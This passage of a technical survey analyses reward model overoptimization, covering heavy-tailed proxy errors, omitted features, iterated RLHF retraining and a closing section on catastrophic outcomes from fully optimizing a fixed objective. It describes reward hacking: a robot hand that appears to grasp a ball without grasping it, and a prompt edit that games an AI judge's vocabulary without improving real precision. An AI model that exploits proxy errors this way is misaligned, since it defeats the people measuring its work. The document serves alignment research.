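The guarantee may be far too strict in practice. Selecting with a proxy that gives harmful outputs low scores makes them rarer than under the reference policy, so the developer could select much more strictly without exceeding the tolerated rate. But a low average error isn't evidence that the proxy scores harmful outputs low, because one output in a million has almost no effect on an average. The developer would have to test the proxy on harmful outputs specifically. Making the reference policy safer also allows stricter selection. If the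 harm occurred in only one of every 10 million ordinary outputs, q could go down to 0.001.

*Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Choosing the tolerated rate requires a judgment about the harm, which can't be made by measuring the proxy. The base rate can be measured, but doing so takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in no more than one of every million outputs, a developer would have to examine about 3 million outputs and find no case of it.

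## When does a better proxy fail to make more optimization safe?

Halving a proxy's average error may let a developer safely optimize much more, a little more, or no more than before. The gain depends on which errors the improvement removes, because optimization exploits some errors much more than others.

### Normal noise

If a proxy's only error is independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score, as Gao and colleagues show. With X for the gold reward and Z for the noise, that fraction is

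Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X has a standard deviation of 1, halving the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.5 raises the fraction from 0.5 to 0.8. But the gold reward has no peak with either proxy, so the better proxy can't postpone one.

The better proxy instead reaches the same gold reward with less computation. Best-of-100 with the noisier proxy raises gold reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the better proxy achieves the same increase with 26 samples.

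This noise does no harm under a KL penalty, where the ideal solution multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Because the proxy score is X + Z, this factor is proportional to exp(X/β) times exp(Z/β). If the noise Z is independent of the gold reward X, the second term doesn't affect the distribution of gold rewards, which shifts exactly as it would with a perfect proxy and the same β. The noise only adds KL divergence, so the gold reward rises less for a given amount of divergence. At 10 nats, the gain is 3.2 standard deviations when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 4.0 when it has 0.5, and 4.5 when there is no noise.

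*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for light-tailed errors in general. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the expected gold reward rises without limit as β shrinks to zero.

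Exponentially distributed error lies at the border between light and heavy tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a proxy as true quality, distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, plus an error of this kind. With an average error of 0.2, expected quality rises to 0.81 when the system selects only the top 20% of outputs, and it stays there under stricter selection. Halving the average error raises this plateau to 0.90, which the system reaches at the top 10%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimization no longer helps but does no harm, as it would under a strong Goodhart's law.

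Normally distributed noise makes the proxy less informative about the outputs it ranks highest. With a noise level of 0.5, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.89 over all outputs but only 0.53 within the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. A negative correlation among the top outputs is therefore a sign that optimization has started to do harm, but a low positive correlation is not.

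### Heavy-tailed error

When the proxy score has a heavy tail, a KL budget does not reliably limit optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, for any average proxy score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that score within the budget.

One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold and making scores above it slightly more common. For example, if the reference policy scores above x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in 100 outputs has an average score about 15 points higher, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Exceeding 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs raises the average just as much, with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of more than 110 nats.

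That second policy behaves like the reference policy in 9,999 of 10,000 outputs, so its average gold reward hardly changes if the gold reward has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it means only that the policy is no better than the reference policy. They also point out that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may well find others.

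Bounding the errors changes the theorem's conclusion, but halving every error doesn't, because half of a heavy-tailed error is still heavy-tailed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives a guarantee for errors that lie within a range of width M. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can raise the proxy's average overestimate by at most M√(K/2). This limit is a tenth of M at 0.02 nats and reaches M, the full range of the errors, at 2 nats, so the guarantee is useful only for small KL budgets. For those budgets, halving M allows four times the KL divergence with the same limit on the overestimate.

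Clipping the scores is the easiest way to bound the errors, but it can create a new error if true rewards vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if its reward stopped changing beyond a certain size.

Heavy-tailed errors also make methods that select high scores fail. When a score is the sum of independent quality and error, and the error has a much heavier tail, an extremely high score is probably due almost entirely to error. Strict enough selection therefore picks outputs with extreme errors and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average gold reward returns to the reference policy's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that expected quality rises and then falls back to its unoptimized value when quality is uniform and error follows a power law, meaning that the chance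 of an error above x falls as a power of x.

### How long a better proxy postpones the fall

The following estimate is a heuristic, not a theorem. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the best of n outputs has a quality of about √(2 log n). Suppose also that the chance of an error above x is (s/x)^t, so the largest of n errors is about s·n^(1/t). Here s is the scale of the errors, and a smaller t means a heavier tail. The errors take over when

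s·n^(1/t) = √(2 log n).

The right-hand side hardly changes as n grows, so halving s multiplies the n at which this happens by about 2^t, or about 8 for t = 3 and 1,000 for t = 10.

With t = 3, the errors take over at about 10,000 samples when s = 0.2 and about 110,000 when s = 0.1. The increase is 11-fold, above the factor of 8, because the right-hand side also grows a little. Average quality peaks much earlier, probably at a few hundred samples for s = 0.2 and a few thousand for s = 0.1, because even an occasional winner with a huge error lowers the average. A better proxy of this kind delays the fall in average quality, but the fall still happens however small s becomes.

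The factor of 2^t assumes that quality has no upper limit. If quality is capped, stricter selection soon gains little, and quality peaks earlier. When quality is uniformly distributed and the error follows a power law, halving the error only about doubles how strictly a developer can select before quality falls.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for that situation. If the proxy's correlation with quality is ρ, the developer should not select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). Under this rule, the developer can select the top 49% with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99, but would need 0.99995 to select the top 1%.

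The rule gives only the order of magnitude, and it seems too strict. For uniform quality and t = 2.5, a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, direct calculation puts the peak at about the top 10% for a correlation of 0.9, the top 3.5% for 0.99 and the top 0.3% for 0.99995. Even so, best-of-30 selects about as strictly as the top 3.5%, so it would roughly reach the peak even with a correlation of 0.99, which would be remarkable for a reward model.

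If quality also has a heavy tail, the effect of strict selection depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when quality has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide under strict selection, because an extremely high score then most likely comes from an extremely good output. When the error has a much heavier tail, selection eventually does harm, but the harm may not start until selection is very strict. In one of their examples, it appears only when the system selects about one output in 4 million. A developer who tested best-of-n up to 60,000 samples would see quality rise throughout and might conclude that it would never peak.

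All of these results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drop it, and construct a worst case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality but a heavier tail for worse outputs. In this case, expected quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Even precise measurements of the error's mean and variance therefore cannot rule out this outcome.

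### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for random token strings also looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for such strings were.

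They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, while ordinary outputs averaged 0.33, but it was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the reference policy and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, achieves a high score while staying close to the reference policy.

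This evidence is limited because a sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error, though Kwa and colleagues think the two are unlikely to differ.

If real errors have light tails, the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation, because light-tailed error that is independent of quality produces no peak. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the gold reward are probably dependent, because optimizing a policy toward high errors may also activate features that people dislike. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

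They give an example in which the error's dependence on quality causes trouble even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the ordinary outputs in between. If the system selects the top third by proxy score, average quality is 0.74. If it selects the top 3%, average quality is only 0.31, because most of the very high scores belong to ordinary outputs with large positive noise.

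In the limit, average quality slowly climbs again toward 1, not toward 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because an ordinary output near the upper edge of the range needs less luck to reach a given score. Their point still holds, because average quality never rises above 1, whereas with independent error it would rise forever. A better proxy can remove this limit here if it cuts the standard deviation of the noise below 1, because excellent outputs would then eventually outnumber lucky ones among the highest scores. With a heavy-tailed error, no such reduction would be enough.

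### A missing feature

A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they give the system a proxy that combines revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being.

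Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy to raise the proxy score. The argument applies to any proxy with at least one missing attribute, whatever the optimization algorithm.

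In an invented example of adding a feature to a proxy, true utility is the sum of the levels of four features. Keeping a feature at level s requires 2^s units of resources, and only 40 units are available. All four features start at level 3, which uses 32 units and gives a true utility of 12. The system first uses the remaining 8 units to raise the features in its proxy, then takes resources from the other features until they reach their minimum level.

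| Features in the proxy | Highest true utility along the way | Final true utility, floor at 0 | Final true utility, floor at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 5.2 | −24.7 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 8.5 | −11.4 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Each added feature makes the final state much better, but the final state is still worse than the starting point as long as any feature is missing. The peak hardly changes, so a developer who stops there gains almost nothing from additional features. A developer who tests only moderate optimization would find a proxy with one feature nearly as good as one with all four.

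Including the last feature helps even if its weight is inaccurate. If the proxy gives it only a tenth of its proper weight, the system ends at a true utility of 11.4 with either floor, compared with 1.2 when the feature is left out and the floor is −10. A feature becomes very easy to improve as it is neglected more, so even a small weight stops the system from sacrificing it completely.

That protection depends on the form of the proxy and the costs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about every attribute that people care about, and finds conditions under which their proxies can still be catastrophic.

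### Does leaving something out always do harm?

A missing attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or undesirable (mathematically, the set of feasible states above any given utility must be compact). The missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

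Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy is beneficial. In his example, two features start at 2, for a true utility of 4. Optimizing a proxy that includes only one of them raises true utility to about 4.25, because the floor on the neglected feature prevents the loss.

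The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, suppose an S-shaped curve rescales true utility to lie between 0 and 1. The states keep their order, and an optimizer that ignores a feature still ends up in one of the worse ones, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Developers can ask whether the condition holds without knowing the full utility function, because it depends only on which states are better than others.

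In the example with four features, Neth's Actual Balance condition holds even when the proxy includes three of them and the floor is at 0, because true utility started at 12 and can't exceed 11.1 with the fourth feature at its floor. If all four features had started at 2.5 instead, for a utility of 10, optimizing the proxy with three features would end up raising true utility. Optimizing the proxy with two would still lower it to 8.5, even though Actual Balance wouldn't hold, since no single feature's fall would be enough to cause a loss. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for eventual harm but not necessary.

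Both models describe only where optimization ends. Neth notes that working out how soon the harm begins requires further assumptions about the path to that endpoint.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a limit that would work with an incomplete proxy. If the system must leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, each gain in the proxy is a real gain and overoptimization disappears. This limit restricts what the system affects instead of how far it optimizes. They acknowledge that it is hard to build because it must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

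Gao and colleagues compare this model to a reward model's failure to use relevant features, though a reward model doesn't come with a list of attributes either. The comparison suggests a limit on preference data. More of it reduces random errors about qualities that labelers can see, but it can't reveal a quality they never see, such as whether a piece of advice works out a year later.

### Does accuracy predict resistance to optimization?

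Developers usually judge a reward model by its performance on new comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on new comparisons are equally robust. Their evidence comes from a plot of this loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling, for reward models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data.

The comparison covers a single level of optimization, about 5.9 nats, so it can't show whether reward models with equal loss also peak at the same point. The models had the same architecture and source of labels, and they probably differed more in how many errors they made than in what kind.

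In reinforcement learning, training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores hardly vary. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the differences between them.

Wahi's paper contains a small model that allows an exact comparison of proxy accuracy with the results of optimization. In the model, a system can produce only five outputs, and two proxies score them.

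| Output | Probability before optimization | True reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy with rare errors badly overrates d and e, but these outputs seldom occur. For pairs of different outputs drawn from the original distribution, it scores the better one higher 94% of the time. The other proxy overrates the most common output and is right only 21% of the time. As these accuracies would predict, best-of-n at first raises the average true reward above its original 0.31 with the first proxy and lowers it with the second. But the first proxy's high accuracy doesn't predict what happens with more samples, when the average true reward peaks at 8 samples and then falls toward 0.10.

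Suppose a developer can correct one of the two rare errors, so that the proxy gives either d or e its true reward.

| Proxy | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Best n | True reward at the best n | True reward at n = 100 | True reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Score of d corrected | 99.2% | about 16 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Score of e corrected | 94.9% | 9 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

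Correcting d improves accuracy far more than correcting e, because d is seven times as common. It also doubles the best n and gives the highest peak. But beyond about 200 samples, correcting e works better, because the proxy with d corrected still gives its highest score to e. A benchmark of ordinary comparisons would favor correcting d by more than four percentage points and would not reveal this reversal.

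### Different methods exploit different errors

Wahi also compares best-of-n with two other ways of optimizing the same five-output system. One reweights the outputs freely, as the ideal solution under a KL penalty does. The other can only shift probability a limited amount along one fixed direction, from a toward e or back. It stands in for prompt edits, although Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

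With the proxy that has rare errors, the restricted method is the safest at full strength. It ends at a true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for free reweighting and almost 0.10 for best-of-n, because it can't concentrate entirely on e. The restriction offers no protection with the other proxy, because the overrated output is already common and a limited shift is enough to exploit the error. True reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. These endpoints depend on the maximum strengths that Wahi chose, so they don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

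KL divergence also doesn't measure how exposed a policy is to the proxy's errors. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy scores one of them at 1. The average overestimate starts at 0.33. A policy that chooses the overrated output less often lowers the average to 0.15 with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, while one that slightly favors that output raises it to 0.40 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

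A developer who has tested a reward model with best-of-n has to test it again before using it for reinforcement learning or prompt optimization. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt edit raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

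## Can both be raised together by retraining the proxy?

Many developers optimize the model up to a cap, collect new judgments on its outputs, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and optimize again. If each round makes the reward model reliable a little further from the reference policy, developers can raise the cap, so proxy quality and optimization strength rise together.

### Why the newest outputs are worth labeling

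Optimization makes the errors that matter most appear more often. In Wahi's system with five outputs, one proxy overrates outputs d and e, which make up 4% of the reference policy's outputs but 28% of those that best-of-8 selects. Labelers who judge the selected outputs therefore see these errors seven times as often. Best-of-8 also selects the better output c about 55% of the time, so many pairs compare c with d or e, and the reward model can learn from these pairs to lower its scores for d and e.

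The cap determines which outputs labelers compare. At n = 1,000, more than 99% of the selected outputs are e, so almost every pair would contain e twice. Comparing e with itself would provide no information, so it could not show that the proxy overrates e.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early version of this cycle with crowdworkers. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they suspected this was because they had too little data there. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They then added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Since reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once.

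Fresh data usually also means more data, so a controlled test compared two 52-billion-parameter policies whose reward models each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model learned only from the original comparisons. The other learned from an equal mixture of original comparisons, comparisons of best-of-n outputs and comparisons of outputs from optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so the source of the comparisons mattered even when their number did not change.

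The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the original pairs, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of the pairs from optimized policies. Better outputs are harder to tell apart, so later rounds may need more labels for the same improvement.

### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues use their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of repeated retraining. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add, so k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d from the reference. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward, and k rounds add up to

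R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Every round repeats the single-round curve from its beginning, so the developer does best by stopping each round at the curve's peak, at distance exp(a/b − 1). Over k rounds, the total distance is then k·exp(a/b − 1) and the reward is k·b·exp(a/b − 1), both k times their single-round values. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds raise the peak reward from about 1.8 at d = 4.5 to about 7.2 at d = 17.9. If the policy covered the same distance in one round, its reward would be −2.8, which is lower than before any optimization.

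The KL divergence at the peak is the square of d, so it grows even faster, from 20 to 321 nats. A developer who caps KL divergence from the original reference policy would have to raise the cap sixteenfold.

Retraining can either substitute for a better reward model or complement it. If the total distance stays at 4.5, splitting it into four rounds adds 2.5 to the reward when b is 0.4 but only 1.9 when b is 0.3, since the better proxy has fewer errors to repair. If the developer instead optimizes to the peak in every round, three additional rounds add 5.4 when b is 0.4 and 9.3 when b is 0.3.

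The formula can't hold for every k. At a fixed total distance, it gives a reward that grows without limit as the rounds become shorter, because the single-round curve is too steep near d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some unknown minimum distance per round. The formula also implies that a hundred full-length rounds would raise the gold reward by 179 standard deviations. That is implausible, so a and b would have to change as good outputs became harder to improve.

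Retraining also does not change the losses captured by a, which Gao and colleagues link to noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart). If noise lowers a from 1 to 0.8, the peak of every round falls by 39%, and four rounds reach about 4.3 instead of 7.2.

### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and a new reward model guided 6,000 steps of PPO.

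The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when the policy restarted from the original reference each round. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most designs, and all designs still showed a little overoptimization after four.

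Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than in the first round, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Average scores also hid some remaining errors. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round the distance between them grew again at high KL divergence. It grew fastest in the first round.

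Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it departs from the assumption that distances add across rounds. The policy started from the same point each time and trained against a better reward model. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula for k rounds assumes, did worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

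This result doesn't refute the formula, which predicts the highest reward when each round stops at the peak. The rounds here ran for a fixed number of steps with a very light KL penalty, so a policy could start the next round already overoptimized. A cap on optimization matters more when the policy carries its mistakes into the next round. Averaging a policy's weights with its starting weights, which undoes part of each round's change, produced steady improvement, but the most overoptimized runs didn't recover.

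### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained a chat model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta trained reward models on annotators' rankings of chat responses. After the public launch, it tested each version on users for a week. The true objective in these tests was engagement, which can itself be a poor proxy for what is good for users.

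The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that successive reward models predicted correctly, for rankings of responses in existing conversations.

| Reward model's latest training data | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
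| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model did little better than guessing on the next month's pairs. Retraining restored its accuracy without lowering it on earlier pairs. When annotators chatted with the characters, the September model's accuracy on later pairs was between 50% and 51%. Changes in the product and its users may explain part of this decline, so it doesn't measure the effect of optimization alone.

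Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, all except version 12. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. In the test on users, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

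Meta then decided that each new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons with the previous one, and ideally about 60%. The next three versions stayed under this limit, and engagement rose again. A single failure is weak evidence for that exact threshold, but the rule is easy to apply because it requires no estimate of KL divergence.

Gains showed no clear sign of levelling off. Version 14 had the largest increase in the share of users who engaged, 8.8%. But Nie and colleagues also added image generation and changed the training algorithm along the way, so we can't attribute all of the growth to retraining.

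In a separate test of fresh data, two models were trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The fresh prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. This test varied the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not the labels, but the result also supports using data from near the current policy.

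### When correct labels are not enough

Retraining can fail even if every label is right. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulate a policy that chooses a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which affect true utility. Utility has a single peak, but the reward model is linear, so its score rises without limit in some direction. After every step, the reward model is retrained on the exact utility of the policy's latest choice. The policy still drifts into the 47 irrelevant dimensions, and true utility falls.

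In a simpler example, answers of 300 words are best, but the reward model can only score length linearly. If it is trained on short answers, it favors longer answers without limit. The policy then produces very long answers, and retraining on those makes the reward model favor ever shorter ones. Limiting the change in length to 50 words per round would keep the answers close to 300. But small steps are not always enough, since the policy in the 50-dimensional simulation also moved only a little at a time.

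Gauthier and colleagues ran a second simulation with a small neural network as the reward model and found that such collapses were especially likely when the network was too small to represent true utility. A larger network could make ordinary retraining work much better. Both simulations kept at most the 50 most recent samples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the data.

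Gauthier and colleagues propose that the policy should account for how its outputs will change the next reward model. The practical version of their method estimates the reward model's errors from the change in its scores after its latest update. They tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters. On 817 questions, another language model preferred the new method's answer 242 times and ordinary retraining's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version with direct access to the correct preferences won 440 times and lost 256, so most of the possible benefit depends on information that developers lack.

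### Labelers who can't judge the new outputs

The main objection to retraining is that the new labels may repeat the old mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If the people judging it can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, a reward model trained on another thousand of their comparisons will learn the same error, and optimization can then exploit it further.

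The formula for k rounds can include this objection. Suppose labelers can recognize only a share s of the errors behind b, so retraining repairs that share and the remaining losses accumulate over the whole distance. The reward becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + s·b·log k),

and both the distance and the reward at the peak grow by a factor of k^s instead of k. The table uses a = 1, b = 0.4 and four rounds.

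| Share of errors that labelers recognize | Peak at d = | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 0% | 4.5 | 1.8 |

A developer who assumes that labelers recognize every error will stop at d = 17.9. If labelers recognize only half, the true reward there is 2.2, compared with 3.6 at d = 9.0. Experiments with a gold model can't measure s, because they set it to 100% by design.

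Labelers can also be able to judge responses but answer the wrong question. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More of the same comparisons wouldn't have helped, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best response instead.

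Replacing people with the model's own judgments makes the problem worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other without outside data can converge on the same shortcuts. It cites URPO, a system in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge.

Supporters of assisted oversight reply that AI systems can help labelers find flaws they would otherwise miss, which would raise s. Gao and colleagues see training from human feedback as a first step toward one such scheme, recursive reward modelling, though they note its theoretical limitations.

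*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a related idea during training. A separate language model searches the outputs that training is reinforcing for suspicious patterns and turns them into written criteria. A judge then checks new outputs against these criteria, and outputs that match receive a lower reward. This could detect flaws that no comparison of two outputs reveals, like the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories, but it can penalize only what the separate model identifies as flaws.

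None of these retraining experiments compared labelers with and without AI help, so they provide no measured evidence for assisted oversight. The closest result concerns additional human reviewers. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, and training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. When accuracy was measured against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, it stayed at 59.0% after the same training. Adding reviewers therefore exposes individual mistakes that would hide a real improvement, but AI assistance would have to catch the mistakes that all three reviewers share.

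## What happens if available optimization keeps growing?

Better labels, larger reward models and repeated retraining can all raise the amount of optimization at which true performance peaks. Cheaper computation and more capable models also let developers optimize harder. Whether developers can eventually remove a cap on optimization depends on which grows faster, the optimization available or the amount the proxy can withstand.

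### Two growth rates

Best-of-n is the simplest case. Under the data law of Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of samples. Less favorable assumptions require much faster growth. The table shows the factor by which comparisons must increase. Its last two rows assume that the proxy's error falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

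| Basis for the estimate | If samples double | If samples grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound in the data law | 2 | 1,000 |
| Dataset built to approach that bound | 4 | 1 million |
| Formula of Huang and colleagues | 8 | 1 billion |
| Formula of Sriraman and Block | 16 | 1 trillion |

A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need 300 trillion for a 1,000-fold increase under the formula of Huang and colleagues, or about 37,000 for every person alive. AI systems could supply that many labels, but the proxy would then learn the AI systems' mistakes too.

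But developers have little reason to increase n that much. Even with a perfect proxy and normally distributed rewards, going from 1,000 samples to a million raises the expected gain only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reached 10 nats would reach about 40 if it were twice as long. If the data law also held for reinforcement learning, the extra 30 nats would require about ten trillion times as many comparisons. This extrapolation is probably far too pessimistic, because ten nats of reinforcement learning change the gold reward much less than ten nats of best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues also have not tested their law with policy training.

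The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning gives almost the opposite answer. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d grows in proportion to the number of steps and b falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 1, b starts at 0.4 and every tenfold increase in size lowers b by 0.1. Doubling the usable number of steps then requires a reward model 7.4 times as large, and the next three doublings require further factors of 3.6, 2.5 and 1.9. From the fourth doubling on, the usable number of steps would grow faster than the reward model. After four tenfold increases in size, b would reach zero and the gold reward would never fall.

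That forecast is probably too optimistic. All the proxies behind the trend in b were trained on the same 90,000 comparisons. In the selection problem that the data law comes from, 90,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.9 standard deviations, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. The fitted curve exceeds that limit once b drops to about 0.25. Real reward models generalize better than the selection problem allows, so the true limit may be higher, but a larger network can't learn preferences that can't be inferred from its training data.

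The two extrapolations disagree too much to settle whether proxies will keep pace with reinforcement learning. Part of the problem is the use of KL divergence as the unit of measurement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and then reached a higher peak. The proxy score might be a better common scale, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for how it grows.

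A larger policy may add less optimization pressure than expected. In their experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy and moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. Both policies were small by current standards, though.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund and colleagues study the extreme case of this growth in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and fully optimizes a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. They call the proxy a consequentialist objective because it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

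They define a catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting without knowing what people want. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from optimizing, with full competence, an objective unrelated to the true one. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

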